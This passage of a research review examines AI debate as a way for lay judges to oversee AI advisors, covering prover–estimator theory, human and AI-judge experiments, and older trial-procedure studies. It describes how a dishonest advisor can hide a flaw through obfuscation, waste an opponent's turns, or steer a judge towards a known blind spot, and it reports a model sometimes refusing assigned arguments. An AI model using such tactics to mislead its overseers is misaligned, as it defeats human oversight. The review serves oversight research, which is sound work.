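The prover earns points by catching the estimator in a contradiction. Its score in each round is proportional to *a*(*m* − *p*), where *p* is the probability the estimator earlier assigned to the claim. The value of *m* is 1 if the claim comes out true when the answers to the smaller claims are drawn at random from the estimator's new probabilities, and 0 if it comes out false. The prover sets *a* to 1 if it says *p* is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, the judge's own answer replaces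 *m*. Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that gives dishonest figures early loses more when the contradiction appears.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose the prover breaks a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither advisor can tell which. The estimator can say that one part is false and give each a 75 per cent chance of being true, so it can reject the claim without locating the mistake. If the prover picks a part that is true, the estimator is wrong by only 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake in the same way at the next level, the error falls to about 6 points. After five levels it is below 0.1, so the prover gains almost nothing from a flaw that nobody can find.

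The prover in effect bears the burden of proof, and Shin's model would put the agency in that role. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the estimator can compete with the prover using a moderate amount of extra computing, as long as the prover splits each claim into only a few parts. The computing required includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* parts, which is 4,096 for four parts but over a billion for ten.

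An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. If each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a payment is lawful only when twelve conditions all hold, a 1 per cent doubt about each can add up to a 12 per cent doubt about the payment, so ρ is 12.

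An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrects the error. Even with the correction, the protocol rejects some true claims because it cannot distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one.

The guarantee also applies to average scores over many debates, not to each verdict. An honest prover can count on an average score of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. Such a small advantage may help in training, where advisors can debate many thousands of times, but it offers little to a claimant with one case.

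Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether the judge needs an opposing advisor. Debate assumes that the two advisors are equally capable and that one is truthful, which they doubt is realistic. They show that a single advisor is enough if the conclusion would stay the same when a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. If the conclusion stays the same with up to 1 per cent of the judgements wrong, for example, then a false conclusion requires more than 1 per cent to be wrong, and 300 random checks would find at least one of these about 95 per cent of the time. The full protocol also prevents the advisor from changing its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check.

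Random checks help little when a single wrong step decides the result, as one lodger's wages do in the claimant's case. An opponent that can find that step helps the judge much more.

### When the debate is too short

Judges also have limited patience. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey model a debate in which each advisor can reveal a fixed number of facts. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, the advisors can withhold facts but not invent them. If each advisor has enough turns to reveal everything that matters, the judge reaches the right answer, because either advisor can present the full case. If they are even one turn short, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible.

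The shortage does the most harm when one side has more to prove. The payment, for example, is lawful only if twelve conditions hold. Suppose the judge considers each as likely as not. If all twelve hold but the agency's advisor has time to prove only ten, the judge will see a one in four chance that the payment was lawful. The claimant's advisor need only avoid mentioning the other two. An advisor can also waste its opponent's turns by raising objections that sound alarming but have an innocent explanation.

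Debate does better in this model when each fact is a separate piece of evidence for one side or the other. The judge's error then depends only on how much more evidence one side has left unsaid than the other. Kovařík and Carey also suggest a simple test that a court could use, repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed. If the order makes a large difference to the result, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

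Their model leaves out general claims that an opponent can later hold an advisor to, although they consider such commitments critical to debate's success. Halving depends on these commitments, because an advisor that states the figures at the midpoint commits itself to a claim about half a million steps in one turn.

### Which claims break into steps?

Kovařík and Carey contrast a debate about the solution to some equations with a debate about which of two immigration policies is better for society. The right solution to the equations is always the most convincing one because anybody can check it, but a compelling falsehood may win the policy debate. Claims about automated institutions range between these extremes.

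| Claim | How advisors could break it down | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| The rules give this claimant $400 | By steps in the calculation | One step |
| The program misread 30,000 files | By groups of files | One file |
| The system treats single parents unfairly | By groups of files, after choosing a measure of unfairness | The measure, then one file |
| The rules are justified | In no agreed way | The argument as a whole |

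Halving works best for a claim about a single payment, provided the file is correct and the law is clear. But the whole verdict then depends on one check, so an advisor that knows of a mistake the judge makes consistently has a strong incentive to steer the dispute towards it.

A claim of unfairness is harder to settle because the advisors may agree on every fact. Suppose the agency's system flags 1,000 of 10,000 single parents for fraud and 500 of 10,000 couples, and 60 per cent of the flags in each group are correct. The agency's advisor says the system is fair because a flag is equally reliable for both groups. Its opponent says the system is unfair because it wrongly flags 400 single parents but only 200 couples. Both are right about the numbers, so halving will never lead them to a file they disagree about. The judge has to decide which kind of equality matters before the advisors can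 help her by counting.

It is even harder to settle whether the rules are justified. A debate about whether the state should count other people's wages against a claimant might cover the cost of the scheme, the risk of fraud and what members of a household owe each other. Irving and colleagues suggest having one advisor summarise all the considerations and letting the other attack any part of it. They expect this to work when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but are unsure about other cases. The advisors could still settle smaller factual questions, such as how much the rule saves. But the judge would have to weigh that saving against the hardship the rule causes, and the advisors cannot reduce that judgement to something she can look up.

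## Do lay judges reach the truth when AI systems debate?

In most experiments on debate, researchers take a question with a known answer, assign one advisor the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one, and count how often the judge picks the right one. A judge who guesses is right half the time. The judge weighs a page or two of argument as a whole, much as a juror would, and the advisors do not repeatedly halve their disagreement until one step is left.

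### Stories the judge cannot read

In the first tests with people, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had participants debate hard reading-comprehension questions in one or two turns. These debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to the review of earlier work in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

Longer debates worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. She could ask questions and decide when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered her score. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right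 in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story.

Michael and colleagues also examined why judges went wrong. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges decided wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge could miss the blank field in the claimant's file this way. In 46 per cent of the wrongly decided debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of the wrongly decided debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A court could prevent this by requiring a second round.

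When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted little, repeated itself and was bad at lying. Judges were right more often when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got the same result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and used the one it rated most persuasive. On the same kind of story questions, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In parallel tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made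 the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

These judges were not typical citizens, because Khan and colleagues recruited thirty people, trained them and kept the twenty-one who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. Khan and colleagues also warn that their result depends on verified quotations. Without such quotations, a debater assigned the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. The benefits case would need certified extracts from the claimant's file for the same purpose.

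### When nothing is hidden

Debaters can help a judge who cannot see the text by showing her the right passage. But much of what an automated institution does would still puzzle a lay judge even if she had every record.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with weaker AI models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, debate also beat having the judges answer alone. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

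An experiment at New York University came closer to the benefits case. Five judges who could not program had to decide what a short piece of code would produce from a given input, much as a judge in the benefits case would have to decide how the agency's program handles a blank. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that they were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies.

Those figures are weak evidence about debate, because the models could not defend a wrong answer convincingly. One program counted sentences beginning with "I", and a consultant assigned the wrong answer insisted that "Hello world" qualified through a kind of abstract logic. The judge recognized that this was wrong. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to argue for an answer it could tell was wrong, or changed sides. On harder questions, the model defending the right answer made mistakes too. The researchers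 dropped the project and did not count it as evidence against debate. It is still unknown whether people who can't program can judge a well-argued dispute about code.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People judging a debate about an invented story have no reason to favour either answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges started within five points of even odds in 91 per cent of debates. But a citizen asked whether a benefits agency broke the law may already distrust the agency or the people who claim from it.

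*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on people with such prior beliefs. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Each session took about eleven minutes and had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

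The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after each session.

| Judges' prior belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

The overall advantage of ten percentage points after debate is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Among sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which chance could easily explain. Both groups improved by about seven points with debate, so the smaller advantage doesn't show that debate works less well on sceptics. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse and sceptical ones better, but that difference was not significant. Each person also judged several claims, so the 448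 sessions are weaker evidence than 448 separate people would be.

The judges were still overconfident. The paper measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50 per cent" to every claim would score 0.25, so judges' stated probabilities were only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

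Combining the paper's figures for consultancies gives judges an accuracy of 84 per cent when the consultant was right and 37 per cent when the consultant was wrong. Of the 140 sessions in which a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half ended with the judge choosing the wrong one.

### Unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 507 people, the most in any of these experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 served as both debaters and as the consultant. It was the most capable advisor that any of these studies had put before human judges, though stronger models have appeared since.

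The questions covered ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person first chose which of two general statements was true, such as whether or not humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. For aircraft, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research and gave up. The false specific statement always fitted the false general one. People chose again after reading three rounds of debate, in which each debater could write up to 100 words per round. Each person judged only one question, and the debaters had no hidden text and no verified quotations.

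Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, among the 92 people who read a debate. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

Even after the sixteen-point rise, accuracy was not significantly better than guessing. Of the 92 people, 53 (57.6 per cent) were right, and guessing would produce 46 on average. A result at least that far from 46 would occur by luck nearly one time in five. The difference from consultancy after the session, about nine points, is not significant either.

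Accuracy before the debate was only 41 per cent, partly because of the study's design. Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics and kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Only 20 per cent of those with a false general belief picked the true specific statement before the debate. This meant more people could switch from a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse. Even people who ignored the debate and guessed at random the second time would, on average, have done better than 41 per cent.

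Looking at who changed their minds is more informative, because a useless debate should make people who were right switch about as often as people who were wrong. Two other groups in the experiment also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so their answers can be compared too.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Right, then switched to wrong | Wrong, then switched to right |
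|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| Debate only | 92 | 38 | 53 | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |

After consultancy, people changed their minds about equally often whether they had been right or wrong, so their answers did not become more accurate overall. After debate, people who had been wrong were much more likely to switch than people who had been right (35 per cent against 16 per cent across all three debate groups). Accuracy among the 324 people in these groups rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. An increase this large would rarely occur by chance, even allowing for some people having read the same debates.

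So debate probably helped these judges, but ten points is a better estimate of the gain than sixteen. About four in ten judges still had the wrong answer after a debate. In every version of the experiment, people who began with a false general belief were right at most 48 per cent of the time after reading a debate. A judge who misunderstands how the agency works might have similar trouble with the benefits case.

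In every debate, exactly one of the two statements was true. Real advisors could both be wrong, for instance if the program did count the lodger's wages but the law allowed it for a reason neither advisor mentioned. Carro and colleagues also wrote the false statements themselves, and no outside experts checked any of the statements. A dishonest advisor that could choose what to claim would look for the falsehood judges are most likely to believe, and it might succeed more often.

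### Does the lesson carry over to another question?

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. After the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, the new question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that supersonic aircraft carried passengers should have found this question easier.

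Before the debate, 50.6 per cent of this group answered the first question correctly. Afterwards, 58.4 per cent answered the second correctly. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to a new question, since people who answered the question they had seen debated did almost equally well. But the plausible range for the second figure is 49 to 67 per cent, which includes the rate expected from guessing. The two figures also come from different questions, which may not be equally hard.

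This part of the experiment matters more for a public institution than for training AI. A citizen who has learned how the program treats a blank field should be able to work out what it did with someone else's file. There is no good evidence yet that judges of AI debates can do this.

### Voting and discussion

A court or citizens' panel could have several people judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues used existing data to estimate how this would work. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided by majority vote. The groups' verdicts were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When confident voters were given more weight, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains from before to after the debate are significant. Weighting the votes added only two correct verdicts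 after the debate.

On these figures, a majority vote of three people is only a little more accurate than one person's judgment. This is expected, because if three people are each right 58.6 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 63 per cent of the time.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy in either group. The group of 127 read the debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while their average confidence rose by five points. The group of 105 discussed the question with two AI models that had each been told to argue one side. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change well within the range of chance.

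Confidence was more useful for picking out the best judgements. Carro and colleagues found that 74 per cent of answers were right among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more after a debate. In the story experiments, Khan and colleagues found that people who were at least 75 per cent sure were right 94 per cent of the time. An institution could treat a hesitant verdict as a reason to investigate further, but it would then need another way to decide the cases that puzzle judges most.

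### AI models as judges

Letting software judge the debates would be cheaper, and several studies have compared software with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o was 69.8 per cent accurate, about as good as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent when the researchers told it to adopt the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs.

Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results. Their AI judges could often answer correctly without a debate, and hearing one could lead them to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while that of three other leading models barely changed.

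To imitate people with opinions, the researchers then instructed models to hold a general belief that was either true or false. Debate usually strengthened Claude Sonnet 4's adherence to its assigned belief, whether true or false, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about ten points. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions also told the models to revise their belief if given strong reasons, and the two demands together might have confused them.

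Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent, because a judge in the minority usually switched to the majority's answer whether or not its own was right. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models and personalities, where accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

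### What the critic has to add

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied why debate helps some judges and not others, using AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a second, the critic, says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend a position it thinks is wrong. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct.

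In each of five pairs of models, a stronger model argued and a weaker one judged. Debate beat consultancy in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked the solution far less once a critic had spoken, treating the objection as one more opinion to report. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their explanation would also fit an earlier result, in which Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful gain from debate with smaller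 models on similar tasks.

For the claimant, the first condition means that an advisor must be better than the judge at recognising an unlawful cut. That seems easy to meet when the judge is a layperson and the advisor has the file. The second requires the judge to open the file and look at the blank field instead of just noting that the advisors disagree about it. In the technology experiment, people had nothing to check claims against because the researchers told them not to consult outside sources. This may partly explain why accuracy stayed so far below the level in the story experiments.

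In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a single independent criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This result may not hold when advisors have assigned sides. A critic who is free to agree has less reason to attack a correct solution. But an advisor paid or trained to oppose the agency will always find something to say, so the agency's advisor needs a chance to answer.

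*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion demands too much of a weak judge. It proposes that the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This resembles the halving method, but it relies on the AI systems to cooperate.

### Would one good advisor do as well?

In most of these experiments the consultant is wrong half the time, which makes consultancy a poor alternative to debate. An ordinary AI system that chooses its own answer would often be right much more than half the time, and so would a judge who simply believed it.

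In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 84 per cent of the time with a truthful consultant and 37 per cent with an untruthful one. If those rates held, judges would be roughly as accurate with a single advisor who was right about 70 per cent of the time as they were with debate, and more accurate with a better advisor.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people working with one AI advisor that chooses its own answers. They first re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered questions better than either people or the model did alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and those who exchanged none did best. This pattern did not appear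 for questions about stories, where people had no knowledge of their own to use. Recchia and colleagues think people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and trusted the model when they didn't, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the model gets wrong. The 2022 result is therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

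Prior knowledge cannot explain the gains in the COVID-19 and technology experiments in the same way, because both experiments recorded what people believed before the debate. Someone who already knew the answer would count as right before and after the debate, and so would not add to the gain.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and spent about twenty minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants were right 74 per cent of the time without the suggestions and 73 per cent with them. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it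 was wrong, because when they found nothing against it, they often took that as a sign that it was right.

A smaller test in the same paper included a very short form of debate. People who chatted with GPT-3.5 were right 69 per cent of the time, and people who also read one argument for each answer were right 73 per cent. The model alone scored 75 per cent. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published experiment in which any such procedure made human judges more accurate than hearing a leading model argue for the answer it had chosen. They did not test a debate of several rounds.

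Overall accuracy, however, is the wrong thing for a public institution to maximise. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 cuts, of which 100 are unlawful, and its own chatbot defends them all. If judges responded as they did in the COVID-19 experiment, they would recognise 37 of the unlawful cuts and approve about 760 of the 900 lawful ones. With debate, if judges were 70 per cent accurate whichever side was right, they would recognise 70 of the unlawful cuts but approve only about 630 of the lawful ones. Debate would produce about 90 fewer correct verdicts overall, but almost twice as many people with a good case would win.

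Always believing the agency would give 900 correct verdicts out of 1,000 but help none of the people it had wronged. Whether the extra mistakes against the agency are acceptable depends on what follows from a verdict. They take some staff time if the agency only has to look at the file again, but they cost public money if it has to pay.

### From stories and vaccines to a benefits agency

The human studies differ in almost every respect, but the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy is fairly similar across them. The figures below are the percentages of final judgements that were correct.

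| Study | Judges | Advisors | What judges could check | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | University debaters and researchers | People | Verified quotations | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | The same group | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | Selected, trained annotators | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 78 | 88 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Online participants with known views | GPT-4o | Citations | 60 | 70 |
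| Carro and colleagues | Online participants | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 49 | 58 |

Except in the early GPT-4 debates, adding an opposing debater raises judges' accuracy by about ten percentage points each time. Their final accuracy varies much more, from 58 to 88 per cent. It is highest with practised judges, genuine quotations and questions on which nobody has an opinion. Quotations are the easiest of these for an institution to supply, but no study varied them while holding the judges and questions constant, so their separate effect is unknown.

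The story experiments resemble a dispute over one claimant's file. Both advisors have read a document that the judge has not, the answer is somewhere in it, and the software guarantees that quotations are real. But an agency's records are far larger than a short story, and they may be incomplete. Welfare disputes are also often political or ideologically charged, and Michael and colleagues note that debate might work differently on such questions.

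Claims about COVID-19 come closer to provoking the strong feelings that people have about a public agency. But scientists had already settled the claims used in the experiment, and either advisor could cite published articles as evidence. By contrast, only the agency knows how its program treats lodgers, and it has an interest in the outcome. The technology questions are unfamiliar, as an automated system is, but they are simple questions of fact. Whether a cut was lawful also depends on what the statute means by a household, and the two advisors could quote the same sentence and disagree about its meaning.

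All of these experiments with AI debaters also gave both sides the same model, so they don't show what happens when the agency can afford a more persuasive advisor than the claimant can. A test closer to the proposal would use decisions that a court has already found lawful or unlawful, give both advisors the records, and let ordinary people open those records themselves. Most of the decisions should be lawful, as they would be in practice, so that researchers could count how many of the few wronged claimants the lay judges recognise.

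## What do experiments on trials and opposing experts show?

Psychologists were testing adversarial procedures on people in the early 1970s, long before anyone proposed AI debate. They and later economists varied conditions that the AI studies have mostly kept fixed, such as who looks for the evidence, how much each side knows and the penalty for lying.

### Partisan and neutral investigators

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began this work at the University of North Carolina. In an experiment they published with Allan Lind in 1972, students judged the case of a man who had used force against someone who attacked him in a tavern. The judges heard fifty facts, half suggesting lawful self-defence and half suggesting the opposite. In the adversarial version, one student read the facts for the prosecution and another read those for the defence. In the other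 version, one person read all fifty. The researchers had led half the judges to expect that the defendant was guilty.

Judges who expected guilt convicted significantly more often when they heard a single presenter than when they heard two. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the facts against the defendant. For judges who did not expect guilt, the procedure made no significant difference. A judge who already distrusts the benefits agency might likewise keep a more open mind if two advisors present the case.

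The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska objected in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* that the experiment did not test whether judges reached the truth. The case had no correct verdict, so the judges who followed their bias may have been right. The judges also received every fact as established, which Damaska thought made the presentations more like closing arguments than evidence. He added that a procedure can reduce false convictions without reducing the total number of errors. The COVID-19 debates avoided the first problem because their claims had known answers.

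*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports a second experiment, on the search for evidence. In it, 104 first-year law students investigated a similar case by buying facts with points, at a price that rose with each purchase. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a favourable verdict. The researchers told the others to help the judge decide fairly and accurately, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The researchers also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

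Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts that advocates will search harder than a neutral investigator. The law students acting as advocates did so only when the evidence was against them. Advocates who faced another advocate bought 27.5 facts on average when a quarter of the facts favoured their side, but only 17.0 when three quarters did. Neutral investigators bought between 19 and 24 in every condition.

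Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, while neutral investigators passed on a representative selection. The table shows the percentage of facts favouring one side, both among the facts investigators found and among those that reached the judge. The last row shows the percentages favouring the partisan's side.

| Investigators | 25 per cent found | 50 per cent found | 75 per cent found |
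|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Two partisans | 36 | 50 | 64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 33 | 60 | 88 |

Two partisans made a lopsided case look closer than it was because the weaker side searched harder. About 7 of the weaker side's 27.5 facts would favour that side, and about 13 of the stronger side's 17 would favour the stronger side. If each side showed only its favourable facts, about 35 per cent of what the judge heard would favour the weaker side, almost exactly the share observed. Lind and colleagues note that this effect is useful if the first facts to turn up are unrepresentative. Otherwise it hides the strength of the better case. Using two partisans did not give the judge more facts, since she received 18 to 20 different ones whichever kinds of investigator she had.

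The experiment in the last row suggests that appointing a neutral expert may not be enough if the benefits agency's own advisor defends the cut. When one investigator was neutral and the other partisan, evenly balanced evidence reached the judge as 60 to 40 in the partisan's favour, because the neutral investigator reported both sides and the partisan reported only one. These figures are partly a reconstruction, as some students faced an opponent who did not exist and the researchers matched them into pairs afterwards.

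People may prefer the adversarial procedure even when it is no more accurate. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution* describes an experiment that led each of 111 male undergraduates to believe he faced a charge he knew was false. They considered the adversarial procedure fairer. A benefits agency that adopted rival advisors might therefore receive fewer complaints without making better decisions.

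### When only one side knows the fact

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) compared the adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in a game with a right answer, which Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) describe in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*. Two players disputed a sum of money, and a third, the referee, had to decide between them. "Mr. Right" should have won, and his opponent, "Mr. Wrong", knew a fact that discredited his own case.

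In the adversarial version, the referee stayed passive until the decision, and the two parties controlled which facts came out. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) reports that in both versions, auditors enforced a rule against perjury, and a party that falsified or embellished information forfeited everything it could have won.

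When only Mr. Wrong knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. In another condition, the researchers gave Mr. Right a clue to what his opponent was hiding, so that the two parties' information was correlated. The results then reversed, with the adversarial procedure doing better. A likely reason is that Mr. Right needed some idea of what was missing before he could ask for it, and with a clue, he had a stronger motive than any referee to pursue it.

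When a program has made a mistake and only the agency understands the program, the agency is in Mr. Wrong's position. The claimant has not heard of the blank field, so her advisor would not know to ask about it. On this evidence, she would do better with a judge who investigates than with an advisor of her own, unless the agency has to disclose something first. Even a partial disclosure, such as a list of the fields in her file or a log of changes to the program, might be enough to prompt her advisor to ask what happens when a field is empty.

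Investigators had an easier task in the game than they would have with an agency. A referee's question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to be honest, and the perjury rule made honesty the safer choice. One of the players also knew the fact, whereas an agency may no longer understand its own program.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined cases in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Shin's model predicts that adversarial judges will do better in these cases because they can draw conclusions from the better-informed party's silence. The referees did not reason this way. Guerra and colleagues report that in the 2004 version of the study, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the money equally, which in a dispute over $200 leaves the party in the right $100 short. For a benefits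 court to gain the advantage Shin describes, the law will probably have to state explicitly which side bears the burden of proof.

Guerra and colleagues ran their own experiment on what the two procedures cost. In their game, each side spends money to win, and the side in the right gets a head start, which is larger the more inquisitorial the procedure. With $100 in damages and a head start of $20, their model predicts that the two sides will spend $80 between them and that the side in the right will win 52 per cent of the time. With a head start of $60, it predicts that they will spend $40 and that the side in the right will win 68 per cent of the time. Participants spent less under the more inquisitorial procedure, and careful defendants won more often. But the higher win rate is weak evidence about real courts, because the researchers built the advantage of the side in the right into the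 rules.

Participants also settled more cases out of court under the adversarial procedure, as the model predicts when a trial is expensive. This is a drawback for the public, since a private settlement with the claimant would leave everyone else's files unexamined.

### Two experts, one with a reason to lie

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested whether people can learn from two informed experts when one expert gains by misleading them. In the experiment, 324 university students answered maths problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They had 60 seconds to choose between two possible answers to each problem. A correct answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents and a blank cost nothing.

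A control group worked alone. For the others, the researchers picked two participants at random before each problem to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the group "a" or "b". One expert gained 50 cents for every person who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every person who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. The group knew how the experts were paid but did not know which expert was which.

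According to cheap talk theory, people should ignore both experts because they can't tell which one is honest. Boudreau and McCubbins then added features of a real trial, such as penalties for lying, checks on what the experts said, and a chance to give reasons. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points. Effects on the experts' truthfulness are relative to competition alone, and effects on the group's correct answers are relative to the control group. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

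| Condition | Experts telling the truth | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14* |
| $1 penalty for each lie | +41 | +51 |
| $15 penalty for each lie | +44 | +56 |
| 50 per cent chance of a check | +5* | +23 |
| 50 per cent chance of a check, $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Certain check | +22* | +54 |
| Experts exchange reasons | −11* | +44 |

In Boudreau and McCubbins's results, much of the gain from hearing competing experts came from problems on which both experts gave the right answer. When both did, the chance of a correct response rose by 37 percentage points. On the other problems, people who heard competing experts earned no more than people who worked alone. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that competition alone makes experts truthful enough for people to decide better.

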